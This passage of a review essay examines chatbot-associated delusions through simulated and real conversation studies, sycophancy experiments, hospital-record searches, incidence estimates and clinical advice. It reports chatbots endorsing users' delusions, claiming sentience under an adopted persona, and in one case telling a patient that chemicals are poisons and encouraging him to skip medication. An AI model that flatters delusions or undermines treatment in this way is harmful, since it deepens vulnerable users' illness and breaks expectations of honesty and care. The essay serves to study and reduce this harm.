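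Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of long conversations directly. In September 2025, a researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, Lee thought he was a system administrator who could edit reality. The chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

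The researchers then gave five models a set of test prompts, preceded by all of this conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it. Each model treated the earlier replies as its own, and human raters scored what it wrote next. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk and tended to get worse when given more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer and intervened more firmly when given more of it.

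Some of the unsafe replies accepted Lee's premises, and others added new material to them. Still others tried to keep him safe without questioning the simulation, for example by treating a dangerous plan as a bad move within it. ChatGPT similarly offered the London and Californian patients milder versions of their beliefs. The safer models often admitted that "they" had been wrong earlier in the conversation, so that the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal.

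Lee was not a real patient, and all the results come from one conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. The researchers took 589 excerpts, most of them close to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people in the Stanford collection. After each user message, they had another model write the next reply, then set that reply aside and went on to the user's next original message. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed the behaviour in question.

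They tested six OpenAI models, three from Anthropic, four from Google, two from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series and one from xAI. This table covers some of the models and three of the behaviours, and gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Attributes grand significance | Claims or implies sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 18.1 |
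| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 |

Every model did better than the original replies, but the comparison is poor because Moore and colleagues had picked these stretches of conversation for the original chatbot's bad behavior. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85% to 37%. Much of that drop probably comes from the selection, and some may reflect memory features and standing instructions that the original chatbots had and the test did not. The repeated GPT-4o run is a fairer baseline for newer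 models, and GPT-5.4 still does far better than it.

Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than the smaller Haiku 4.5. A low score for endorsing delusions can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies where that was called for, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4.

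Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. The researchers could read the larger Qwen model's reasoning, which sometimes justified a bad reply as fiction. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive. The user may not have thought it was a story. One of the people in the original logs began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that a character was real.

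An OpenAI model did the judging and an OpenAI model scored best, which might suggest bias. But the same judge gave low scores to GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, and the human raters in the Lee study ranked the models similarly, with recent GPT and Claude models ahead of Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o.

The two studies found different effects of long conversations. GPT-5.2 became safer when given more of Lee's delusional conversation, while GPT-5.4 became slightly less safe when given more of a real user's history. An extra 100 messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours (endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, talking mystically or claiming abilities it lacks) by about four percentage points. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. The results probably differ because Lee's conversation became blatantly delusional, which gave a careful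 model plenty of signs of danger. Real histories mix delusions with recipes, work problems and affection, so the danger may be less obvious.

A smaller test suggests why a chatbot might endorse a delusion even when it can recognise the claim as false. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran conversations between simulated deluded users and several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5 (called 4.5 in one place in the post). The model correctly criticised a delusional claim presented by itself, but endorsed the same claim in conversation. When told to be honest, it corrected the claim, then went back to agreeing within a few turns once the user resumed the subject. Luthra suspects that the model continues its own earlier agreement, which would fit the flywheel in the chat logs, but has not tested this.

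In date order, these studies suggest that OpenAI's models improved considerably between the summer of 2025 and March 2026, the date of the GPT-5.4 version in *DelusionEval*. GPT-5 took part in Lee's delusion in September 2025, but GPT-5.2, released that December, resisted it in the same conversation. Companies have since released newer models, and a result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

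None of these tests can show how a reply affects a person. Lee was an actor, Luthra's users were programs, and the people in *DelusionEval* never saw the new replies. If GPT-5.4 had answered them at the time, they might have calmed down, argued or switched to another chatbot.

### Experiments on people without psychosis

Testing how a chatbot's agreement affects people's beliefs requires randomly assigning them to chatbots that agree or disagree with them. Rathje and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), with more than 3,000 participants who discussed political topics. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them, while those who talked to a chatbot that challenged them became less extreme and less certain. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinion of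 their own intelligence and other good qualities. They enjoyed it more and thought it was unbiased.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of sycophantic chatbots' one-sided facts from those of their praise. The one-sided facts accounted for the rise in extremity and certainty, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This matches the mathematical model in which a chatbot misleads a careful reasoner by choosing among true facts. A company could therefore remove the praise and leave much of the effect on belief. Praise may still matter indirectly, because people who enjoy a conversation come back and get more one-sided facts.

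Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment is closer to the chatbot delusion cases than a political debate is, because the belief is about oneself. A user who tells his chatbot that his wife doubts his mission is also asking it to take a side in a personal conflict.

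These are the only two studies here in which researchers changed the chatbot's replies and measured the effect on people's beliefs. They are strong evidence that the replies can affect belief, and they support the view that a chatbot can make ordinary people overconfident. But neither study tested people with psychosis, and the conversations were short. Participants became a little surer about a political question or about who started a quarrel, which is far from a delusion.

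The effect could be larger or smaller in people with psychosis. Someone in the early stages who is looking for an explanation of strange experiences may accept the first confident answer. Once someone is completely certain, he can't become more so, and a chatbot's agreement could only affect how much time he spends on the belief, how far he elaborates it and whether he acts on it. The experiments mostly measured certainty, so they could miss the effects that matter most once a delusion has formed.

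### When contradiction fails

Even if agreement strengthens a delusion, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should simply disagree. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and cite a psychotherapy paper that warns therapists against the "negation reflex" because patients resist being corrected. A chatbot's agreement therefore can't be blamed for everything that disagreement would also have failed to prevent.

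This weakens the common inference that a firm "no" would have stopped the mission to save Europe that a chatbot endorsed in the logs. A "no" may work while a belief is still forming. The people in the political experiments became less certain when a chatbot challenged them, and a man with an overvalued idea might too. But a man who is already manic might only conclude from the same reply that the chatbot's owners had silenced it.

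A chatbot can also reply without agreeing or disagreeing. It can ask how the person reached the conclusion, take the fear or excitement seriously without accepting the explanation for it, or ask when they last slept. The safer models in the Lee study did something like this. Nobody has yet measured how such replies affect a deluded person. The chat-log model included only endorsements, so it doesn't estimate the effect of a refusal or correction.

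The timing of a chatbot's agreement probably matters more than the amount. Five flattering replies in the week when a person is still unsure might do more to strengthen the belief than a hundred after it is fixed. None of these studies sorts its conversations by how fixed the belief was, but researchers could do this with the existing logs by finding the user's last expression of real doubt and comparing the chatbot's replies before and after it.

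### A trial and a natural experiment

Mehta and colleagues call a controlled experiment on delusions unethical, and one that made chatbots more flattering to vulnerable people would be. But researchers could run the experiment in the other direction and make the replies less agreeable than the ones people already get. They could recruit adults who have had a psychotic or manic episode, are now well enough to consent, and already use a chatbot for several hours a week. They would then assign them at random to one of three groups for three months:

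- The first group keeps its usual chatbot.
- The second uses the same chatbot with standing instructions to give evidence on both sides, avoid praise and neither endorse nor flatly deny unusual claims.
- The third keeps its usual chatbot but cannot use it between eleven at night and seven in the morning.

Interviewers who did not know which group each participant was in would measure conviction, preoccupation and distress every two weeks, and all participants would wear a sleep tracker. Each participant would have a clinician to call and would name a relative who could report concerns. Anyone who showed any sign of relapse would leave the trial and receive treatment. The trial would not expose anyone to more risk from a chatbot than they had already chosen to take.

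If the replies strengthen delusions, the second group should do better than the first. If the harm comes mainly from lost sleep, as the New Hampshire psychiatrists suspected in their patient, the third group should do better. If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, all three groups should do about equally well, although that content might differ. By the usual sample-size formula, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a moderate difference in conviction (0.4 standard deviations). Comparing relapses would take many more people.

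A weakness of the trial is that the second group's version might hardly differ from the usual chatbot if the usual one is a recent model that seldom endorses delusions. A finding of no difference would then be little evidence about GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, when many of the disputed conversations took place.

OpenAI could study the effects of ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025, which lasted less than a week, without exposing anyone to it again. Users had not asked for the update, so its timing did not depend on how ill they were. The company could check whether users who were already writing delusional messages in mid-April wrote more of them during the update and fewer afterward. It could also compare users who received the update a few hours apart.

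The analysis would need only yes-or-no labels and dates, so OpenAI could let outside researchers check it without sharing anyone's conversations. It would cover only a few days and measure what people wrote rather than what they believed. But unlike in existing chat-log studies, the change in the chatbot's behaviour would have come from outside the conversation.

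## Who becomes deluded, and whether they would have without a chatbot

Someone who becomes deluded while using a chatbot might have stayed well without it, or might have become ill later, less severely, or in exactly the same way. Clinicians can seldom tell which from a single case, because they can't observe what would have happened to the same patient without the chatbot.

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published their four roles for chatbots in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They defined each role by what the chatbot does, but each also implies something about how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

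| Role | What the chatbot does | Would the person have been ill anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in someone who has never been psychotic | No, or not yet |
| Amplifier | Worsens the symptoms of someone with a history of psychosis | Yes, but perhaps less severely |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user and encourages risky acts | Could be either |
| Object | Is what the delusion is about | Probably |

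A chatbot is responsible for the illness itself only if it acted as a catalyst, and Torous told the Harvard Gazette that this role is very hard to prove. Part of the difficulty is that no one who develops schizophrenia has a history of psychosis before the first episode, so the lack of a history doesn't show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

Torous's example of an amplifier is a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot starts keeping them awake all night. The patient then sees fewer people and gets worse. A chatbot could cause this harm without agreeing with a delusion.

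### Two searches of medical records

In October 2026 Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a study of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there searched the centre's records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, 28 had a psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had used it.

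For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept the patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and assigned the cases to the four roles. They also found 17 psychotic patients whose AI use seemed neutral, which brought the total with recorded use to 45. Of these, 62% came to some apparent harm, but the percentage means little because doctors are more likely to record a patient's ChatGPT use if it seems to be part of the problem.

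Among the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% (17 patients) were in their first episode, compared with 29% (eight patients) of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. With so few patients, the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Age may explain some of the difference, because people in a first episode tend to be young and young people use chatbots more.

The raters thought the chatbot had been an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%) and the object in six (21%). If each patient received one rating, the catalyst and co-author roles together accounted for only four cases. Only 11 of the 28 patients were past their first episode, so at least seven of the amplifier cases were first episodes. The raters must have decided that in those cases the psychosis had already begun when the chatbot made it worse.

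The researchers had to judge whether a chatbot was an amplifier or a catalyst from notes that doctors had written for other purposes. If a patient had been acting a little strangely for two weeks before he started writing to ChatGPT, the chatbot was an amplifier. If the strange behavior began after he started writing, it might have been a catalyst. Few medical records date the beginning of an illness that precisely, so chatbots may have been catalysts in more cases than the small number reported.

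Of the 28 patients, 24 came to the centre after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers note that this model was known for sycophancy. A little over half of the study period fell after the release, so about 16 patients would have come then if cases had been spread evenly. But chatbots also gained many users during the study, and doctors read about "AI psychosis" and started to mention chatbots in their notes. Both changes would have produced more cases after May 2024 even if GPT-4o had not been sycophantic.

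The study covers a single centre, and nobody has validated its rating system clinically. It also depends on what doctors wrote down. When the Danish student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, for example, nobody asked him more about it. Some patients with "no recorded use" may have been using chatbots every day.

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in the notes of 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two assessors agreed that 38 of them had possibly been harmed by using chatbots. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, or about one in 4,900 of all those treated. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves,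 five had an eating disorder, and fewer than five were manic or nearly so. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company when lonely.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about possible harm became clearly more frequent. As at Vanderbilt, the increase could reflect more harm, more users or more attentive doctors. Østergaard, who worked on the study, thinks it caught only "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors in the region do not routinely ask about chatbots, as PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains. He is probably right that many more patients discuss their delusions with chatbots. But most of them may already have been ill, and the Danish notes cannot show whether they would have got worse without a chatbot.

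### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can examine conversations that doctors never hear about. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites this estimate alongside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users, which works out to about 560,000 people a week.

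This number includes people who were already ill, such as a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and asks ChatGPT how to stop the voices, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Between 1.5% and 3.5% of people develop a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, so we would expect some users of such a popular product to show signs of one in their chats.

The figure may also include many people who are well. OpenAI admits in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic in a given week, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag about 0.069% of all users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, and about seven in eight of those flagged would be healthy. These numbers are invented, but they show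 how little we can learn from the 0.07% without knowing the system's error rates. The system must also miss some deluded users, such as those who only ask the chatbot for recipes.

OpenAI warned that its estimate could change significantly as its methods improved. PsyPost later reported that ChatGPT had 900 million users. At the same rate, that would be 630,000 people, but there is no particular reason to think the rate has stayed the same.

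The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers about their friends and family to estimate how many people chatbots push into psychosis. He received 4,156 responses, according to lennxa's *In search of AI psychosis*. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* puts the figure at 1 in 100,000 people a year on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. The survey could include people who never mention chatbots to a doctor. But readers had to judge whether a friend or relative was psychotic and whether a chatbot was to blame, and psychiatrists find both questions hard.

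### How many cases coincidence would produce

Masley (2025) argues in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* that some people will become psychotic while using a chatbot by coincidence, just as some will break a leg. Growth in the number of users would then be enough to produce more stories of users becoming delusional.

The expected number is easy to work out. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and found about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users fall ill at this rate, then:

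800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 new cases a year

That is about 4,100 a week, even if chatbots have no effect on anybody.

Most of these people would be casual users. If a tenth of them use ChatGPT several times a day, that is about 21,000 people. If a fifth of those have grandiose delusions, as in the Pennsylvania and UCLA records, about 4,300 people a year would develop a first psychosis with grandiose delusions while using ChatGPT heavily. Psychiatrists have published four detailed cases, and Morrin's group found 20 in the press. These are far fewer than 4,300, so coincidence could account for all of them.

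The true number of coincidences is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out relapses and assumes that people who are becoming ill use chatbots no more than anyone else. But incidence varies widely between countries, and the studies that Jongsma and colleagues combined may not represent ChatGPT's users well.

So the existence of these cases is not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, but the calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If ChatGPT made one extra person in 100,000 psychotic each year, which is Alexander's strict figure, that would be 8,000 people, a lot of harm for one product. Yet the incidence among users would rise only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, which is within the 95% confidence interval around Jongsma's figure (22.0 to 31.7). National health statistics probably wouldn't reveal the change.

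If Alexander's loose figure were right, the incidence would have risen by more than a third. Clinics for early psychosis would probably have noticed an increase that large, unless many of the people in his estimate never see a psychiatrist. Torous expected a surge in patients and did not see one, which fits the strict figure better.

### Did ChatGPT cause the Danish student's illness?

When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they ask whether the patient took the drug before the reaction began, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking it and returned when he took it again, and whether anything else could explain the reaction. The same questions are useful for the Danish student, whose case is the best candidate for one in which a chatbot acted as a catalyst.

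The student's ChatGPT use apparently came before the mania, but heavy chatbot use can be an early sign of mania as well as a cause of it. Karthik Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, though nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. The student may likewise have uploaded 200 pages of a diary because the mania had already begun.

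His recovery is harder to interpret. He kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and his delusions were gone three weeks after he left, without an antipsychotic. The published account does not give a date when he stopped using it. If he stopped after leaving hospital, his recovery would support the idea that the chatbot had kept him ill, although manic episodes also end by themselves. If he kept using it, his recovery would count against that idea.

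He has not had a second episode, so nobody knows whether heavy use would make him ill again. The Californian woman went back to ChatGPT and relapsed, but by then she was also taking her stimulant again and had slept badly. *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025) describes the same problem in her first episode, where the effects of the chatbot, the lost sleep and the medication cannot be separated.

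The student's age and the strain he was under could also explain the mania. He had no family history, but many people who become manic have none.

His case also came to light through a newspaper's search for Danish cases, when he came forward after reading its article. At Jongsma's rate, a country the size of Denmark has well over a thousand new cases of psychosis a year. Many of these patients will have used ChatGPT, and a few of them will also have slept normally, taken no drugs and had no family history of mental illness. The clearest case out of a thousand would therefore look quite convincing even if chatbots had no effect.

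The student told the newspaper, "If I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened." He knows better than anyone how his ideas developed, but he can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Judging by the log, it very likely shaped his delusions and probably helped to keep them going. It is also a plausible cause of his mania, more so than in the other three clinical cases, but a single case can't establish that it was the cause. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in somebody with no underlying vulnerability, though he adds that nobody knows for sure.

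### A survey of young adults

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing those experiences were. A score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk of psychosis.

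Participants at elevated risk were as likely as the others to have tried a chatbot. But among the 846 participants who had, those at elevated risk used chatbots more often and in more personal ways.

| | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Usually spends over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% |
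| Regards AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Regards AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Regards AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Agrees that AI can reveal they are special, unique or powerful | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| Agrees that AI helps them understand secret messages meant only for them | 6.9% | 24.1% |
| Agrees that they have discovered hidden truths through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |

The difference in session length was small enough to be due to chance, but the others were not. Of the four reasons for using chatbots that Buck and Maheux measured, emotional support correlated most strongly with the risk score (0.33).

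"Elevated risk" is a loose category here. It included 28% of the sample, far more than will ever become psychotic, and Buck and Maheux stress that only a clinician can establish whether someone is at high risk. People who agree with odd statements on one questionnaire may also do so on another. Some of the statements can also be true. One was that AI "interacts with me in a special way because of who I am", which fairly describes a chatbot with a memory feature.

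The survey also covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether people with unusual experiences turn to chatbots, chatbots encourage unusual experiences, or loneliness leads to both. Its most useful result is that young people who may be vulnerable already talk to chatbots about secret messages and special powers, and that this is not rare.

### How good the evidence is for each risk factor

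Clinicians have suggested many risk factors for chatbot-associated delusions. Several, such as lost sleep and stimulants, are well-known triggers of psychosis or mania in general. There is much less evidence that they make chatbots more dangerous, and the grades below rate only that evidence.

| Proposed risk factor | Evidence | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | Moderate | Younger patients use chatbots more |
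| Past or emerging mania | Weak | Heavy use may be a symptom |
| Sleep loss | Weak | May be a symptom, or harmful without a chatbot |
| Drugs and stimulants | Weak | Can cause psychosis by themselves |
| Bereavement | Very weak | A few cases, and grief is common |
| Isolation | Weak | Withdrawal is often an early symptom |
| Long sessions | Weak | People who are already absorbed stay longer |
| Treating the chatbot as a god | Weak | May already be the delusion |

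Early psychosis is the best-supported risk factor, because the Vanderbilt study compared two groups of patients. It also has a good explanation. Julia Sheffield, one of the study's investigators, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. In Kapur's account, everything feels significant to people at this stage, but they can't yet explain why. Diel and colleagues note that people in a first episode were already typing their strange perceptions into search engines. A search engine gives them a list of pages that may contradict each other, whereas a chatbot gives them one answer and invites another question.

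The evidence for a link with mania comes mostly from the Danish and London patients. Manic people have the energy to write all night and plenty of plans to write about, so some of them were bound to have long conversations with chatbots. People who have had one manic episode are also likely to have another, with or without a chatbot. The Danish records contain fewer than five patients with mania or something close to it, compared with 11 with delusions, so the published case reports may make mania look more typical than it is.

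Sleep loss is the factor that could most easily do harm even if the chatbot doesn't flatter the user. A chatbot is available at four in the morning, when friends are asleep. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a breakdown, even if nothing the chatbot writes is obviously unsafe. But mania also reduces the need for sleep, so a relative who finds someone typing at dawn can't tell whether the chatbot is keeping them awake or they are using it because they were already awake. The Danish student slept about eight hours most nights, which shows that severe sleep loss isn't necessary.

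Three of the four clinical cases involved drugs or prescribed stimulants. In the London case, Shah and Morrin concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. To show that drugs and chatbots are worse together, researchers would have to compare people who talked to a chatbot after taking drugs with people who took similar drugs but did not talk to one afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence on prescribed stimulants comes from a single patient, who took them before both of her episodes.

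Two of the four patients had each lost a close relative a few years earlier, but so have many people who use chatbots without trouble. Grief clearly determined what the Californian woman's delusion was about and gave her a reason to start the conversation, though that doesn't show that it made her more likely to become deluded.

Isolation is a plausible risk factor for two reasons. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that lonely people with little support use chatbots for longer, and an isolated person also has nobody to question a strange idea. The three Israeli patients who became psychotic during online relationships were lonely or had recently lost someone. But the Danish student had friends, a girlfriend and a close family, and the London man's partner and friend got him to hospital. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others, so isolation may come after the illness starts.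 Isolation might also delay treatment without causing the illness.

Torous regards very long conversations, with thousands of messages, as a real risk, and thinks voice conversations may be another. The survey's finding on session length does not contradict him, because its top category included every session over 30 minutes, whereas Eugene Torres spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT. The Californian woman, however, became ill soon after she first used a chatbot. Somebody who already believes that the chatbot has something very important to tell him would also be likely to have long sessions.

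Pierre and colleagues treat immersion in a chatbot and deifying it as red flags. Deification works better as a warning sign than as a risk factor. A man who worships his chatbot may already have a spiritual delusion, in which case the worship is a symptom of his illness rather than a cause. Or he may be mentally well and belong to one of the online groups that believe in awakened AI.

These risk factors are all common, and millions of people who are short of sleep, lonely or grieving use chatbots without becoming deluded. Even someone with several of the factors is much more likely to stay well than to fall ill, so the list is little help in predicting who will become deluded.

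### Why a mission appeals

Risk factors do not explain why so many of these people came to believe in a mission rather than, say, a poisoned water supply. For *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* (2021), Louise Isham, Daniel Freeman and colleagues interviewed 15 patients to study the attraction of grandiose beliefs. All of them had found their beliefs deeply meaningful. The beliefs gave them a purpose, a sense of belonging or an identity, or made sense of something difficult that had happened to them. This meaning, which was distinct from arrogance, also seemed to be a main reason the beliefs lasted despite the physical, social and emotional harm they caused.

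The Danish student's delusion offered most of this. He had the Herd to belong to and a job to do because of the tariffs. He was about to finish university, his family was ill, and he could do little about it, but he could work every day on what he believed was saving Europe. He later said that ChatGPT had made him "feel very special". After he recovered, he doubted himself for months, which is understandable after losing a role he had believed was historically important.

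Isham and colleagues also found that patients maintained their beliefs by elaborating fantasies and immersing themselves in related activities. A chatbot makes both very easy. Within a minute, it can give a mission a name, a history and a list of next steps. The patients also complained of having too few chances to talk about their beliefs and experiences, which a chatbot will discuss for as long as the user likes.

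If this is right, people without much purpose or recognition in their lives should be at particular risk, whether or not they live alone. It would also help explain why people continue after they start to suspect flattery, since they stand to lose their mission as well as the argument. But 15 interviews cannot show who is likely to become grandiose. All of these patients already had grandiose delusions, and they may not have used a chatbot.

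### Studies that could separate cause from symptom

In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes the basic difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Sarma's group in San Francisco is collecting psychiatric patients' chat logs to compare with what clinicians know about the patients' mental health. The comparison could show how a person's writing changes as they become manic or psychotic. To find out whether chatbots cause the illness, researchers also need to study people who did not fall ill.

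A case-control study would be the quickest way to get an answer. Researchers would recruit young adults in a first episode of psychosis or mania, and healthy people of the same age, sex and area, and ask both groups for their dated chat logs. They would compare how much each group used chatbots from 12 to six months before the patients' relatives first noticed anything odd. They would have to leave out use in the last few weeks because it may be a symptom. If 13% of the healthy group used chatbots several times a day, about 225 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the odds.

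Even a six-month gap may be too short, since psychosis can develop over years. A second comparison group, of people with a first episode of severe depression, would help. If they had used chatbots just as heavily before falling ill, heavy use would look more like a general sign of developing mental illness than a specific cause of delusions.

A cohort study would follow people from before they became ill, which would make the order of events much clearer. But first psychosis is so rare that, at Jongsma's rate, researchers would need to follow about 90,000 heavy users and 90,000 light users for a year to have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk. A country with national health registers could do this if enough users agreed to share their chatbot records.

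A more practical study would follow people whom clinicians already consider at high risk of psychosis. About 300 light chatbot users and 300 heavy users would be enough to detect a difference if 20% of the light users and 30% of the heavy users became psychotic during the study. The researchers would record everyone's symptoms, sleep, drug use and chatbot use each week to see which changed first. The study could show whether chatbots are dangerous for vulnerable people, but not whether they endanger somebody like the Danish student.

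The follow-up would have to last several years. If chatbots only bring forward episodes that would have happened anyway, heavy users should fall ill more often than light users at first, then less often once the most vulnerable have had their episodes. If chatbots make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, the proportion of light users who have ever fallen ill should remain below that of heavy users.

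Heavy users would still differ from light users in ways that no questionnaire fully measures. The researchers could partly address this by comparing people who spent equally long with different models. If users of a sycophantic model fell ill more often than users of a blunter one, loneliness and lost sleep would be much less convincing explanations, particularly if a company had changed the model without asking its users.

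## What clinicians recommend

Most of the advice on chatbot-associated delusions is expert opinion. Clinicians have adapted it from psychosis treatment, addiction services and older work on shared delusions. Some of the treatments did well in trials, but those trials did not include people whose delusions arose from talking to a chatbot.

| Recommendation | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Treat the psychosis or mania with standard medication | Trials in psychosis and mania generally |
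| Offer cognitive therapy for psychosis | Trials in people with psychosis |
| Ask about chatbots and read the log | Opinion, and cases in which it changed the diagnosis or treatment |
| Restrict chatbots during acute illness | Two patients who were also having other treatment |
| Write a digital safety plan | Opinion, and one patient who had a simple version |
| Make chatbots less agreeable | Experiments on people without psychosis, and tests on simulated or old conversations |
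| Add break reminders and disclaimers | Opinion |

### What to ask a patient

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 psychologists in the United States about chatbots. Three in four said that patients had talked to them about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). A psychologist needs only one such patient to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show that most patients bring it up. Torous warns in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* that patients often keep quiet about chatbots unless a clinician asks.

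His team sent more than 100 clinicians a short description of an invented patient. The man, who has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, has stopped going to a support group that was helping him. He now spends several hours a night with a chatbot that "understands me better than anyone". Most of the clinicians were curious about this, but many did not ask how much he used the chatbot or when. Torous and a group of colleagues have since put together a set of questions:

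- How often does the patient use a chatbot, for how long, and at what times of day or night?
- What do they talk about, and do they keep returning to the same subjects?
- What do they get out of it, and how do they feel afterwards?
- Has it replaced anything that used to help, such as a group or a friend?
- Which chatbot is it, and would they share the transcript?

Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask how far the patient trusts the chatbot and thinks of it as a person, and whether the heavy use coincides with sleeplessness, intoxication or acute stress. Asking what time of day the patient uses the chatbot is particularly useful when a doctor suspects mania, because a patient who feels wonderful may not complain of lost sleep but can probably say when he sent his last message.

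A patient's trust in a chatbot can affect treatment. The London man refused olanzapine partly because of what ChatGPT had told him, so Shah and Morrin recommend considering a chatbot's advice when assessing risk and a patient's ability to make decisions. *Illusions of intelligence, connection and reality* (2025) likewise advises psychiatrists to consider what chatbots tell patients.

In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) recommend asking heavy users about chatbots, and about any secrecy surrounding them, before concluding that a treatment has failed. They describe a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission", and who avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. He had barely improved after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone. A peer-support worker who had got on well with him then confirmed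 that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

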